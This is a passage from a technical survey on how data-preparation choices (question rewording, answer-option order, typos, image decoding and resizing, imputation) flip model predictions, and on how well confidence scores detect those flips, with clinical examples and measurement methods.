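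*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports a larger test, with a clearer result, on a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Before fine-tuning, the model flipped its answer on 74% of predictions when the question was reworded, even though it was right 78.7% of the time. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights cut the flips to 13%, or 114 of 861 predictions. The entropy of a single answer identified the remaining flips with an AUROC of 0.823. Ten of the 114 came from rewordings that changed the clinical meaning or reversed the question, so the task itself had changed. Excluding such rewordings raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.826.

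A hospital could use this by letting the model answer only the 80% of questions on which it is most certain. This restriction lowered the flip rate among the answered questions from 12.1% to 5.7% and the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%. It withheld about 62% of the unstable answers.

A deployer can also look for a prompt that is less sensitive to begin with. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had a language model propose new prompts after seeing examples of failure, and they accepted the best candidate $P$ if it raised

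$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\,F(P) + \lambda_{\text{stab}}\,S(P)$$

where $F$ is accuracy and $S$ is the negative of the flip rate. They compared equal weights of 0.5 with a search for accuracy alone, using three models on each of the three tasks. Rewarding stability lowered the flip rate in eight of the nine cases. Averaged over all nine, it fell from 20.8% to 13.4%, while accuracy fell from 71.7% to 68.0%.

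The largest gain is somewhat suspect. On whether a chart supports an instruction, Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate dropped from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy also dropped, from 63.3% to 52.7%. A prompt that makes a model answer "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero, so a prompt that pushes a model in that direction scores better under the formula. Haiku 4.5's improvement on judging responses is more convincing, because its flip rate fell from 8.9% to 1.8% while its accuracy fell by less than three points. Each figure is based on 50 examples and three runs. All four authors work at Century Health, whose own system, CHARM, does this kind of clinical work and now includes flip rates in its prompt checks.

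### Reordering and adding answer options

Reordering a question's answer options changes none of the wording. Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, tested this on Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that scores all the options in one pass instead of generating text. They used 951 questions with three, five or twelve options. For the three- and five-option questions, they tried every rotation, so that each option appeared once in each position. For the twelve-option questions, they tried six random orders. They counted a question as flipping if any order changed the answer, and 25.8% of the questions flipped.

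They then sorted the questions into thirds by the model's confidence, the probability it gave its chosen option. The right half of the table shows results for a version of Laya that they trained further with shuffled options, using the same confidence cut-offs.

| Confidence | Base model: questions | Base model: flipped | After shuffled training: questions | After shuffled training: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
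| Lowest | 317 | 53.9% | 19 | 73.7% |
| Middle | 317 | 15.8% | 171 | 28.7% |
| Highest | 317 | 7.6% | 761 | 0.7% |

For the base model, the least confident third of questions contains 70% of those that flipped, so low confidence is a useful warning. But the most confident third contains 24 flipped questions, a tenth of all flips. In the most confident fifth, 2.6% of questions flipped.

These figures slightly overstate how well confidence detects unstable answers, because Khan and L averaged it over all the orderings of a question. Someone who asks once doesn't have that average. Suppose one order gives 0.90 for "billing" and another gives 0.55 for "technical". A user who saw only the first answer would trust it, whereas the average of about 0.73 moves the question down the ranking. The averaged score therefore already contains some of the variation it is supposed to detect. Averaging doesn't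 help when two orderings give different answers with high confidence, because 0.95 for one option and 0.95 for another still average to 0.95.

Shuffled training reduced the share of questions that flipped to 7.2%, compared with 11.4% after training on the same examples without shuffling. It also made confidence a better predictor of which answers would flip. The 190 questions below the top confidence group, a fifth of the total, contained 63 of the 68 that still flipped. Accuracy also rose from 69% to 86%, so there were fewer hard questions on which the model's answers could flip.

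Changing the answer to a quarter of questions is not typical of language models. Khan and L ran the same test on Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model. On a set of hardware questions, Gemma changed 2.4% of its answers and Laya changed 31.7%. Laya also does badly in several languages, and its rate on the English questions alone was 19.7%. However, another language model, Qwen, wrote the questions, and Khan and L kept only those for which a second call to Qwen agreed on the answer. This probably lowered the rates by removing many ambiguous questions, which are the most likely to flip.

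In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) gave twelve vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images and changed the answer options in two ways. One version added the option "None of the options is correct" and kept the right answer. This is close to a preparation choice, because a deployer might reasonably include that option. The other version replaced the right answer with the new option, which made the new option correct and so altered the task.

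Fazla and colleagues tested whether uncertainty on the original question predicted which correct answers would turn wrong. Adding the extra option turned 25% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's correct answers wrong, and 29% of GPT-4.1-Mini's. For these two models, eight uncertainty scores predicted the changes with AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.80. The probability of the chosen answer letter, which takes among the least compute, did about as well as any. When the new option replaced the right answer, the AUROCs fell to between 0.53 and 0.65. Average uncertainty also rarely rose in that version, even though accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points across the twelve models. They conclude that uncertainty carries information about fragile answers but is not yet strong enough to predict individual changes.

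Their answers are majority votes over ten randomly sampled responses, so asking the identical question again would also change some answers, just as networks with different seeds disagree. The figures don't subtract these random changes. Uncertainty probably predicts them well, since a close vote is both uncertain and easy to overturn.

### Typing errors and spelling correction

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, dropped apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos in 3,360 French test questions, then gave them to six language models. Altering 5% to 10% of the words changed 4.5% to 11.5% of the answers. Half as many edits changed 3.2% to 7.7% of them.

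Yu and colleagues sorted the originally correct answers into quarters by the margin between the two most probable options. The quarter with the smallest margins contained 63% to 97% of the answers that turned wrong, depending on the model and the number of edits. The only two figures below 80% were for Gemma-3 4B, the smallest and least accurate of the six models. This breakdown covers only about half of all the changes, because the rest went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another.

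All of this is input noise, but running a spelling corrector on incoming text is a preparation choice, and Yu and colleagues tested one. On the heavily edited questions, correction raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points, but their counts of repaired and damaged answers imply that it changed whether 3.5% to 8.1% of answers were right. On clean text it did so for less than 0.6%, so the choice matters mostly for messy input. Yu and colleagues did not break these changes down by confidence.

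### How many unstable answers does confidence find?

The studies report results in different forms, but most give enough information to calculate at least a rough AUROC for how well confidence separates answers that change from answers that don't.

| Study | What changed | Kind of change | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* | Wording of the question | Preparation choice | 0.82 |
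| Khan and L, base model | Order of the options | Preparation choice | about 0.77 |
| Kolbeinsson and colleagues | Wording of the prompt | Preparation choice | about 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Fazla and colleagues | Extra option added | Close to a preparation choice | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Yu and colleagues | Typing errors, missing accents and apostrophes | Input noise | about 0.71 to 0.87 |
| Fazla and colleagues | Right answer replaced | Altered task | 0.53 to 0.65 |

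The values for option order and typing errors are estimates based on the confidence groups. All answers within a group count as tied, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. Yu et al. and Fazla et al. cover only answers that were initially correct.

In every row, confidence picks out the answers that change better than guessing does, but it misses some of them. Some of the differences between rows probably come from the size of the change, because a larger change can flip predictions further from the decision boundary. When Yu and colleagues doubled the number of edits, the share of newly wrong answers in the lowest-margin quarter fell for five of the six models, for example from 97% to 85% for Gemma-3 12B.

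Laya shows the reverse case, in which confidence singled out unstable answers better after shuffled training weakened the effect of position. When Khan and L gave the base model twelve options with identical descriptions, the most favoured position got 4.9 times the probability of the least favoured. After shuffled training, the ratio was 2.2, nearly all the remaining flips were in low-confidence questions, and the estimated AUROC had risen from 0.77 to 0.90. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that the more of the prompt a harmless paraphrase changes, the less the answers agree with the original.

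This reading is only plausible, because the studies differ in many other ways. It would, however, fit the moderate correlation in the EEG study, where some pipelines changed the recordings drastically.

Testing too few variants can also make confidence scores look worse at identifying unstable answers than they are. Khan and L found that trying two random orders exposed only 48% of the unstable twelve-option questions, while trying four exposed 82%. An experiment with three paraphrases will likewise label some unstable examples as stable. If confidence is low for those examples, the experiment wrongly counts it as a false alarm.

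### Does the score itself survive rewording?

Rewording an instruction can change a model's confidence score even when its answer stays the same. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this for ten kinds of confidence score on eleven language models, using ten wordings of the instruction. For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of the scores, which run from 0 to 1, across the wordings that led to the same answer. On two of their datasets, one of science questions and one of general facts, the average standard deviation was between 0.01 and 0.11, depending on the kind of score.

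So most scores change little with wording, but this doesn't show that they are useful, because a constant score would do perfectly on this measure. One score, derived from the model's attention patterns, had an average standard deviation of 0.01 on the science questions, but its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was only 0.55.

The measure also leaves out every case in which the wording changes the answer. Another result from Xia and colleagues is more relevant to those cases. They sampled ten answers to the same prompt and checked whether a score differed more between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. On the two datasets, the extra difference averaged between 0.00 and 0.25. The lowest value belongs to a score computed from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model has produced any answer, so the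 score is the same for all ten answers. It still had the best overall ranking across all their measures.

Suppose one wording leads a model to answer "sepsis" and another leads it to answer "no sepsis". A confidence score that depends mainly on the question will be about the same for both. A low score is still useful, because a doctor will look at the patient whichever wording the hospital uses, but a high score makes both answers look safe. Good calibration doesn't rule this out. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that depended only on how hard each question was had almost perfect calibration.

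Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model's uncertainty under one prompt may not reflect its uncertainty about what the prompt means. They also propose a way to measure how much of the total uncertainty comes from the wording, the language-model counterpart of the pipeline term $I(Y;P)$.

### Decoding and resizing images

Preparing a photograph includes decoding the compressed file into pixels and resizing the result. Software libraries differ in both steps. Some decode JPEG files with a faster, slightly less exact version of the standard formula. Resizing methods also estimate new pixels differently. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest original pixel, bilinear averages four and bicubic uses sixteen. Two libraries can also produce different results with the same method. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) shrank a small synthetic pattern with nearest-neighbour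 resizing in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, one library produced an entirely black image and another produced an entirely white one.

The effects are much smaller on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with three common decoders, and its accuracy varied by no more than 0.03 percentage points. Across six resizing methods, it varied by 1.3 points. *SysNoise* (2023), a later benchmark of more than 20 models, trained ResNet-50 with a different decoder, and accuracy fell by 0.98 points when other software decoded the images. Changing the resizing method lowered accuracy by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. All the sources of mismatch together lowered it by 3.95 points, but they include changes inside the network, such as rounding its numbers, that are not data preparation.

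*SysNoise* also allows a comparison of fixed-model and retrained-model tests. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on bilinear-resized images was 76.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 72.2% when only the test images were switched to nearest-neighbour resizing, but a network trained and tested on nearest-neighbour images reached 76.0%. About 3.8 of the 4.4 lost points therefore came from unfamiliar inputs, and only 0.6 from poorer images. If EEG networks behave similarly, retraining would remove many of the flips in the fixed-model test on brain recordings. Training on a random mix of resizing methods also kept accuracy between 75.8% and 76.4% for all six methods tested.

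Both benchmarks recorded accuracy but not confidence, so they don't show whether models had been uncertain about the photographs that changed class. They also predate the vision-language models that now answer questions about images, and preparation affects those models too. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compared several levels of JPEG compression that people can barely tell apart. On tasks where a model finds markers drawn on an image, changing only the compression level could reorder closely matched models on a leaderboard.

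Many vision-language models also set the number of tiles or image tokens automatically, based on the picture's dimensions. Resizing a picture by a single pixel can change this number. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect with two pairs of images from each source picture. The images in each pair differ by one pixel in height or width, but only one pair crosses the threshold at which the model switches settings. The other pair is a control that measures how often an answer changes between right and wrong after a one-pixel change that doesn't trigger a switch. The researchers also run each image from the crossing pair under both settings, which separates the effect of the setting from that of the pixels. Recording the model's confidence in the same experiment would show whether it is lower for answers that depend on the switch.

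*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) constructs pairs of images that have different correct answers but become bit-for-bit identical after the standard resizing step. A person can see the difference in the full-size originals, but the model receives the same input for both, so no uncertainty score can tell the two images apart. The same was true of the two patients whose records became identical once averages filled the gaps.

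## How should disagreement be measured and compared with confidence?

A team can test whether confidence is lower for predictions that depend on how it prepared the data. To do this, it has to choose a set of pipelines, separate their effect from the seed's, measure how much the resulting models disagree on each input, and compare that disagreement with confidence. The choice of pipelines comes first because every later measurement depends on it.

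### Choosing the pipelines

An alternative is defensible if a competent analyst could choose it without knowing how it affects the predictions. For example, an analyst could defensibly fill a missing lactate value with the last measurement or the average, but not with the next measurement, because a system at the bedside would not have that value yet.

In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated three published social science studies under hundreds of combinations of analysis choices. They used a scheme from Del Giudice and Gangestad that separates choices where the options are equally good, choices where one option is better for reasons known in advance, and choices where nobody can yet tell. Del Giudice and Gangestad would analyse only equally good options together, since other choices often change the quantity under study. That seems too strict for a classifier.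 Whether a patient has sepsis doesn't depend on how the hospital fills in missing data, so a measure of disagreement should include options that nobody can yet rank as well as equally good ones, and exclude only those that analysts know to be worse.

Deciding whether to drop pipelines that merely perform badly is harder. On BCI-IV-2a, half of the EEG pipelines scored close to guessing and may have caused most of the flips. Linde and colleagues cite a similar complaint by Auspurg, who argued that a political science study overstated the uncertainty because most of its 3.6 billion combinations were inferior. Linde and colleagues still kept text classifiers that had scored below the best one in the original study, arguing that an overall score doesn't show which texts a classifier gets wrong. This argument is good when the labels feed into a later analysis, but weaker when the prediction is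 the final product. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) kept only networks whose error rate was within three percentage points of the best, and a team could apply the same rule to pipelines.

Dropping pipelines that fall below an accuracy cut-off lowers the maximum possible disagreement among the rest, because two networks that are both 95% accurate on a two-class task can disagree on at most 10% of inputs. A tight cut-off also drops some pipelines by chance, since an accuracy of 80% measured on 500 patients has a standard error of 1.8 points. The team should therefore set the cut-off in advance, apply it to validation data with several seeds per pipeline, and report the flip rate with and without the dropped pipelines. In a fixed-model test, a pipeline may do badly only because the network never trained on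 data prepared that way. If the clinic could receive such data, dropping the pipeline would hide errors the network could make there.

Near-duplicate analyses cause the opposite error. Linde and colleagues imagine an analyst who averages a billion observations, then repeats the calculation a million times, each time leaving out one typical value. The results would be almost identical, so the average would look robust.

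The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose a team fills a missing lactate value with the mean, the median, the mean without outliers, or the last measurement. If the three kinds of average lead to "no sepsis" and the last measurement leads to "sepsis", pipeline disagreement (one minus the share of the most common class) is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if the team gives half the weight to the last measurement and splits the other half among the averages. Neither weighting is absolutely correct, but the second gives the same result when someone adds a fourth kind of average. Comparing the prepared inputs before training reveals most duplicates.

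Adding a single option can also change the overall result. Linde and colleagues re-tested a finding that children spend more time with classmates who are about as helpful as they are. Only 47 of 324 combinations (15%) clearly supported it. Linde and colleagues had added a squared version of the original similarity measure. The finding was clearly supported in 41 of the 162 combinations that used the original measure (25%), but in only 6 of the 162 that used the squared version (4%).

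Some pipelines give no answer for some inputs. In the same study, the language model Teuken failed to classify more than half of the texts, and these failures were spread unevenly across the political parties. Leaving them out would distort the sample, so a team should count "no answer" as a separate outcome.

### How far defensible analyses spread

One team's list of alternatives may be too narrow. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used AI agents to measure how much analyses of the same data can vary. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and made its own decisions about cleaning, missing values, variables and the statistical model. Runs across three datasets, four language models from 2025 and five prompt versions produced 4,946 analyses. An AI auditor checked them for serious flaws and passed 3,303.

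The analyses that passed still disagreed widely. One dataset came from surveys of American voters, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match their stated ideology. Estimates of the effect ranged from negative to positive.

The prompt also affected the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis. This share differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between a prompt that called the hypothesis implausible and one that demanded the strongest possible evidence for it. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The auditor rejected more than half of the analyses from the two prompts that asked for supporting evidence, and excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap but did not close it.

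These figures don't measure how many diagnoses would flip, because they concern estimated effects rather than predictions about individuals. They also combine the effects of data preparation with those of the statistical model, the prompt and the language model's randomness. They do suggest that prompting a language model is an easy way to draw up a longer list of pipelines. A team that tries this should write a prompt that doesn't hint at the result it hopes for, and should finalize the list before counting flips.

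### Finding the choice that matters most

Once all the pipelines have run, the team can work out which choice causes most of the variation. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose a method called DECIDE, which compares analyses that differ in only one choice. Let $j$ be the option taken for that choice, $b$ the settings of all the other choices, and $f(j,b)$ the result. With variance as the measure of spread, the method gives two numbers:

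$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}_j\, f(j,b)\big] \qquad \text{main effect} = \mathrm{Var}_j\big(\mathbb{E}_b\, f(j,b)\big)$$

The total effect of a choice is the spread between its options with all other settings fixed, averaged over those settings. The main effect is the spread between the options after averaging each option's results over the other settings.

The main effect and the total effect can differ greatly. Suppose that taking logarithms raises a patient's predicted probability of sepsis from 0.2 to 0.8 if the pipeline fills gaps with averages, but lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2 if the pipeline carries values forward. The average prediction across the two ways of filling gaps is 0.5 with or without logarithms, so the main effect of taking logarithms is zero. The total effect is 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3.

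Rewolinski and colleagues found a real case of a choice that matters almost entirely through its interactions with other choices, in a dataset that researchers have used to debate whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier. Across seven choices and 1,728 combinations, whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had the third-largest total effect (1.035) but the smallest main effect (0.001). Analysts often judge importance by the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the results, but this choice also ranked last by that method.

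For steps with two settings, such as those in the EEG study, the main and total effects can be calculated directly from the Walsh–Hadamard coefficients. The main effect of step $k$ is $a_k^2$, and the total effect is the sum of the squares of all coefficients that involve $k$. Hou and colleagues applied the decomposition to accuracy, which can stay almost constant while many predictions change. To see which steps affect individual predictions, a team could instead let $f$ be the predicted probability for one recording, calculate each step's total effect, and average it over recordings.

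Averages can hide rare failures, so Rewolinski and colleagues also let the analyst use the largest range instead of the average variance. They simulated twelve choices with two options each. One choice lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points, but only when six others were each set to a particular option. That choice ranked last by average variance and first by largest range.

DECIDE can rank only the choices on the list, and it needs the result of every combination. Some choices apply only under certain settings. For example, the threshold for rejecting a stretch of EEG has no effect if the pipeline rejects nothing, so the team should calculate its effect only over pipelines that use rejection.

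### Crossing pipelines with seeds

To separate the effect of the pipeline from that of the seed, a team can train several networks with different seeds under every pipeline. Suppose it trains five networks under each of eight pipelines, 40 in all, and compares their predictions for two patients. The first patient's prediction depends on the pipeline. All five seeds give the same prediction within each pipeline, but five pipelines give "sepsis" and three give "no sepsis". The second patient's prediction depends on the seed, with three of the five seeds giving "sepsis" under every pipeline.

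| | Pipeline-dependent patient | Seed-dependent patient |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for sepsis among all 40 networks | 25 | 24 |
| Pipeline disagreement, if all votes are pooled | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Pairs from the same pipeline that disagree | 0% | 60% |
| Pairs from different pipelines that disagree | 54% | 48% |
| Difference between the two rates | +54 points | −12 points |

The pooled votes are almost the same, but the difference is visible when the predictions are compared in pairs. Five networks that split three to two form ten pairs, of which six (60%) disagree. For the pipeline-dependent patient, the eight pipelines form 28 pairs, of which 15 (54%) combine a "sepsis" pipeline with a "no sepsis" one.

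Subtracting one rate from the other has a simple justification. Let $q_A$ be the share of all possible seeds that lead to "sepsis" under pipeline $A$, and $q_B$ the share under pipeline $B$. The disagreement between pipelines, minus the average disagreement within them, is

$$\big[q_A(1-q_B) + q_B(1-q_A)\big] - \big[q_A(1-q_A) + q_B(1-q_B)\big] = (q_A - q_B)^2$$

The difference is therefore zero if the pipeline has no effect on how the seeds vote, and positive if it does. With only five seeds, it can be negative by chance. The seed-dependent patient is an extreme case, because it gets exactly three votes under all eight pipelines, which is far less variation than random seeds would normally produce. These errors average out over many patients, provided the team doesn't replace the negative values with zeros.

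Simpler designs would misjudge these patients. With one network per pipeline, the vote for the pipeline-dependent patient is five to three. That is also the most likely vote for the seed-dependent patient, for whom each network has a 60% chance of predicting sepsis. A deep ensemble trained under one pipeline, however large, would show disagreement for the seed-dependent patient but none for the pipeline-dependent one.

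In a fixed-model test, the team needs to train only five networks, all under the reference pipeline. Each network classifies eight prepared versions of every record, which again gives 40 predictions per record.

### Choosing a score

The flip rate and pipeline disagreement count only changes in the predicted class, but other scores use the probabilities. The table compares these scores for three patients and eight pipelines, using the probability of sepsis averaged over seeds.

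| Probability under five pipelines | Probability under the other three | Flip rate | Pipeline disagreement | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.375 or 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.375 or 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.40 |

The flip rate has two possible values in the first two rows because it depends on which pipeline is the reference. It suits a hospital that already has a pipeline and wants to know how often another would give a different answer, while pipeline disagreement suits a team with no preferred pipeline. Each score has the same values for the first two patients, and both scores are zero for the third, even though that patient's predicted probability of no sepsis rises from 5% to 45%.

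The standard deviation and the range both capture all of these changes. The range depends only on the two most extreme pipelines, so it never shrinks as the team adds more. Both scores also depend on calibration, since overconfident networks push probabilities further apart and make the same disagreement look larger. The pipeline term $I(Y;P)$ from the chain rule also captures these changes and depends on calibration.

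The flip rate also depends on the threshold. In the sepsis study by Siddappa and colleagues, no calibrated probability was above 0.27, so a threshold of 0.5 would have given every patient a flip rate of zero, even though the alert lists differed. A hospital should count flips at the threshold that triggers its own alerts, and report the standard deviation as well.

None of these scores shows the direction of a change. Chen (2026), in *Quantifying the Sources of Instability in LLM-Based Stance Analysis of Public Discourse*, keeps the direction by calculating a signed difference for each unit $i$:

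$$\Delta_i = m(P_2(r_i)) - m(P_1(r_i))$$

where $r_i$ is the raw data, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are two pipelines, and $m$ is the measured quantity. For a classifier, $m$ would be the predicted probability averaged over seeds. If filling gaps with averages lowered the predicted risk of nearly every patient with a missing lactate value, the signed differences would show it even if few predictions flipped.

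Chen compared two pipelines on 256 YouTube interviews with 41 public figures, treating each figure as a unit. One pipeline used captions to separate the guest's words from the interviewer's, and the other used the audio. The pipelines also produced sentences of different lengths, so the comparison covers both differences. A language model labelled each sentence. For each speaker, $m$ was the correlation across videos between the share of negative sentences and the share of emphatic sentences.

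Changing the pipeline moved this correlation by 0.41 on average and reversed its sign for 24% of speakers. For the four speakers with at least 16 videos, the average change was only 0.13. The others had four or five videos each, too few for a stable correlation, so much of the 0.41 is probably noise. An absolute difference is never negative, so noise raises its average instead of canceling out. Random variation between seeds inflates the measured difference in the same way when a team compares pipelines with one seed each.

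The share of negative sentences changed by only about six percentage points on average, so checking only this share would have given little sign of the larger changes in the correlations. Chen also replaced the language model's labels with a list of keywords. This changed the correlation by 0.76 on average, and for 27 of the 41 speakers it had a larger effect than changing the pipeline. Data preparation can therefore have a real effect without being the main source of instability.

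### A score that combines confidence and sensitivity

Banerjee and colleagues combine an ensemble's confidence with its sensitivity to small changes in the input. For an input $x$ to a two-class task, their consistency score is

$$c(x) = \Big|\bar f(x) - \tfrac12\Big| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\big|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\big|$$

Here $f_k$ is the probability from network $k$, $\bar f$ is the average over $M$ networks, and $v_1,\dots,v_S$ are copies of the input with a little random noise. The noise goes into the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the network. The score is high if the average probability is far from 0.5 and the noise barely changes the individual probabilities.

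They tested it on movie reviews, paraphrase detection and two tabular datasets about people, which they converted to text. For each combination of dataset and model, they fine-tuned 100 networks with different seeds, then checked whether a score from one, five or ten of them predicted disagreement among all 100. In most settings, the score predicted disagreement better than distance from 0.5 alone, sensitivity to noise alone, or an earlier score based on one network's confidence. Most of the improvement came with the increase from one network to five. The small ensembles came from the same 100 networks that defined the disagreement, which probably makes the larger of these ensembles look slightly better than they are.

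These results measure only variation between random seeds, because all the networks for a task used the same prepared data. An ensemble trained under one pipeline could still get a high score for the patient whose prediction depends on the pipeline, if it is confident and insensitive to noise.

A natural adaptation is to replace the noisy copies with versions of the same record prepared in other ways. Suppose a hospital's networks all output 0.95 for a patient under five of eight preparations, including its own, and 0.05 under the other three. The score is the distance from 0.5 (0.45) minus the average change (0.34), which is 0.11. A patient with a probability of 0.70 under every preparation would score 0.20 and rank as more stable, despite the lower confidence. Banerjee and colleagues did not test this version. Their proof that small ensembles give reliable scores relies on a network's output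 changing smoothly over a small neighbourhood of the input, and a different preparation can move the input far outside that neighbourhood.

### Testing confidence

The test should use the confidence score that the hospital would actually have, from its own network or ensemble under its own pipeline, rather than an average over all the alternatives, as Khan and L did. If the test retrains models, the disagreement should come from networks that did not supply the confidence score.

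A rank correlation between confidence and disagreement uses the whole range of both scores and needs no threshold. But it gives no special weight to confident predictions that flip, which are the ones a hospital is least likely to check. It is also hard to interpret when most inputs have zero disagreement.

The AUROC for predicting flips handles those ties better, but it can hide the same danger. For example, two confidence scores could both have an AUROC of 0.80. With the first, the flips are spread evenly among the least confident 40% of stable predictions. With the second, four fifths of the flips have lower confidence than every stable prediction, and the rest have higher confidence than every stable prediction. If flips were rare and a doctor reviewed the less confident half of all predictions, the doctor would catch every flip with the first score but miss a fifth of them with the second.

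The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common flips are, but the doctor's workload does. Suppose a confidence threshold flags 60% of the predictions that flip and 20% of those that don't. If 20 in 1,000 predictions flip, about 6% of the flagged predictions are ones that flip, compared with about 43% if 200 in 1,000 flip.

The flip rate within confidence bands answers the hospital's question more directly, as Khan and L's results by confidence third did for option order. The most confident band needs many inputs. If none of 200 predictions in it flipped, the true rate could still be about 1.5%. A team should also report seed variation in each band, because it can change the conclusion, as these invented figures show:

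| Confidence | Disagreement, same pipeline | Disagreement, different pipelines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 35% | 40% | 5 points |
| Middle third | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Highest third | 1% | 6% | 5 points |

The disagreement due to the pipeline is equally large in every confidence band, so confidence does not predict it. Two thirds of all disagreements between pipelines are in the lowest band, so low confidence seems to predict most of them, but nearly all of those would have occurred with a change of seed alone.

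To test whether disagreement helps find errors that confidence misses, a team can also predict errors from confidence alone, then from confidence and disagreement together, and compare the AUROCs on new inputs. In the EEG study, the combined score did slightly better than softmax entropy on PhysionetMI, but it used 128 predictions per trial instead of one, and averaging more predictions can itself improve error detection. A fairer comparison would compute the confidence score from a similar number of predictions, for example from an ensemble.

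### How few pipelines or seeds distort the result

With only a few pipelines, the measured flip rate for each input is a rough estimate, and this weakens its correlation with confidence. Let $q$ be an input's true flip rate over all defensible alternatives. If a team tests $n$ of them, drawn at random, the expected correlation is roughly

$$r_{\text{measured}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]/n}}$$

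The last term in the denominator is the noise from testing only $n$ alternatives. If $q$ averages 10% and follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 1.8, most inputs almost never flip, a few flip often, and the fraction under the root is $n/(n+2)$. A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as about 0.35 with two alternatives, 0.39 with three, 0.45 with eight and 0.49 with 32. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but the same noise also shrinks rank correlations.

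A team can check how noisy its flip rates are by splitting its pipelines randomly into two halves, calculating each input's flip rate from each half, and correlating the two sets of rates. If the correlation is low, the flip rates are too noisy to conclude much from a weak relationship with confidence. The check is only approximate when the pipelines combine the same few steps, because the halves then share most of their settings.

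Using too few seeds can weaken or strengthen the correlation between disagreement and confidence. Random flips in predictions add noise, which weakens it. But changing the seed tends to flip low-confidence predictions, and counting those flips as pipeline disagreement strengthens the correlation. Adding seeds may therefore be a better use of computing time than adding a ninth or tenth pipeline.

The number of inputs also matters. A team can get a confidence interval by resampling its test data many times and repeating the calculation each time. It should resample whole patients, not single recordings, because recordings from one person resemble each other.

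### Stable predictions can still be wrong

Only one class is correct for each input, so the share of pipelines that are right can't be larger than the share that give the most common prediction. If pipeline disagreement averages 10% over a test set, the pipelines' average accuracy can't be higher than 90%. But disagreement can be zero at any accuracy, because all the pipelines can lead to the same mistake.

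Pipelines share the raw record, the training labels and usually the network design, so they can also share mistakes. If a laboratory mixed up two blood samples, every pipeline would start from the wrong lactate value. Networks trained with different seeds also share mistakes. In Banerjee and colleagues' paraphrase task, a team would send predictions with low consistency to a human reviewer. This rule missed about 40% of the errors when the score came from one network. It still missed about 15% with all 100 networks, because the ensemble's answers on those inputs were consistent but wrong.

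## Can the variation be added to the estimate or trained away?

A team whose predictions depend on the pipeline can average predictions over several pipelines and report how much those predictions differ, train the network to make the same prediction under all of them, or choose one pipeline and use it everywhere.

### Averaging over pipelines

To average over pipelines, the team prepares each new record with every pipeline on its list and takes the mean of the class probabilities. The entropy of this mean includes the pipeline term $I(Y;P)$, which the team should also report separately. In the example with outputs of 0.95 and 0.10, the hospital would see a probability of 0.525, with 0.62 of the 0.998 bits of uncertainty due to the choice of pipeline. This breakdown is useful to a doctor because a new blood test may resolve uncertainty that comes from a missing lactate value.

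A team that retrains for each pipeline has to keep every resulting network and run them all for each new patient. If the model is fixed, the only added work is the extra data preparation.

*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik et al., 2025) describes a fuller procedure for predicting numbers, based on the Predictability–Computability–Stability (PCS) framework, which tests whether results survive other reasonable choices in a data analysis. The procedure trains several kinds of model on several prepared versions of the data, keeps the $k$ combinations that predict best on validation data, and refits each on random resamples. The median of the refitted models' predictions is the final prediction, and their spread gives the uncertainty.

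Most experiments have tested only part of the recipe. Azizi and colleagues used one prepared version of each of 17 datasets, and their main variant kept only the best model. That selection would have discarded the variation between pipelines even if they had started with many. They included data cleaning in a separate case study. *PCS-UQ* (2025), a large test of the framework, covers only variation between samples and leaves data cleaning to future work. *JUCAL* (2026), which calibrates ensembles of classifiers, recommends adding data-cleaning choices back in for real projects.

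### Multiple imputation and Rubin's rule

Statisticians have long averaged over one kind of preparation choice, the values that fill gaps. Multiple imputation fills each gap $m$ times with random draws from the values that are plausible given the observed data. The analyst runs the same analysis on each of the $m$ completed datasets, averages the estimates, and calculates the variance with Rubin's rule:

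$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B$$

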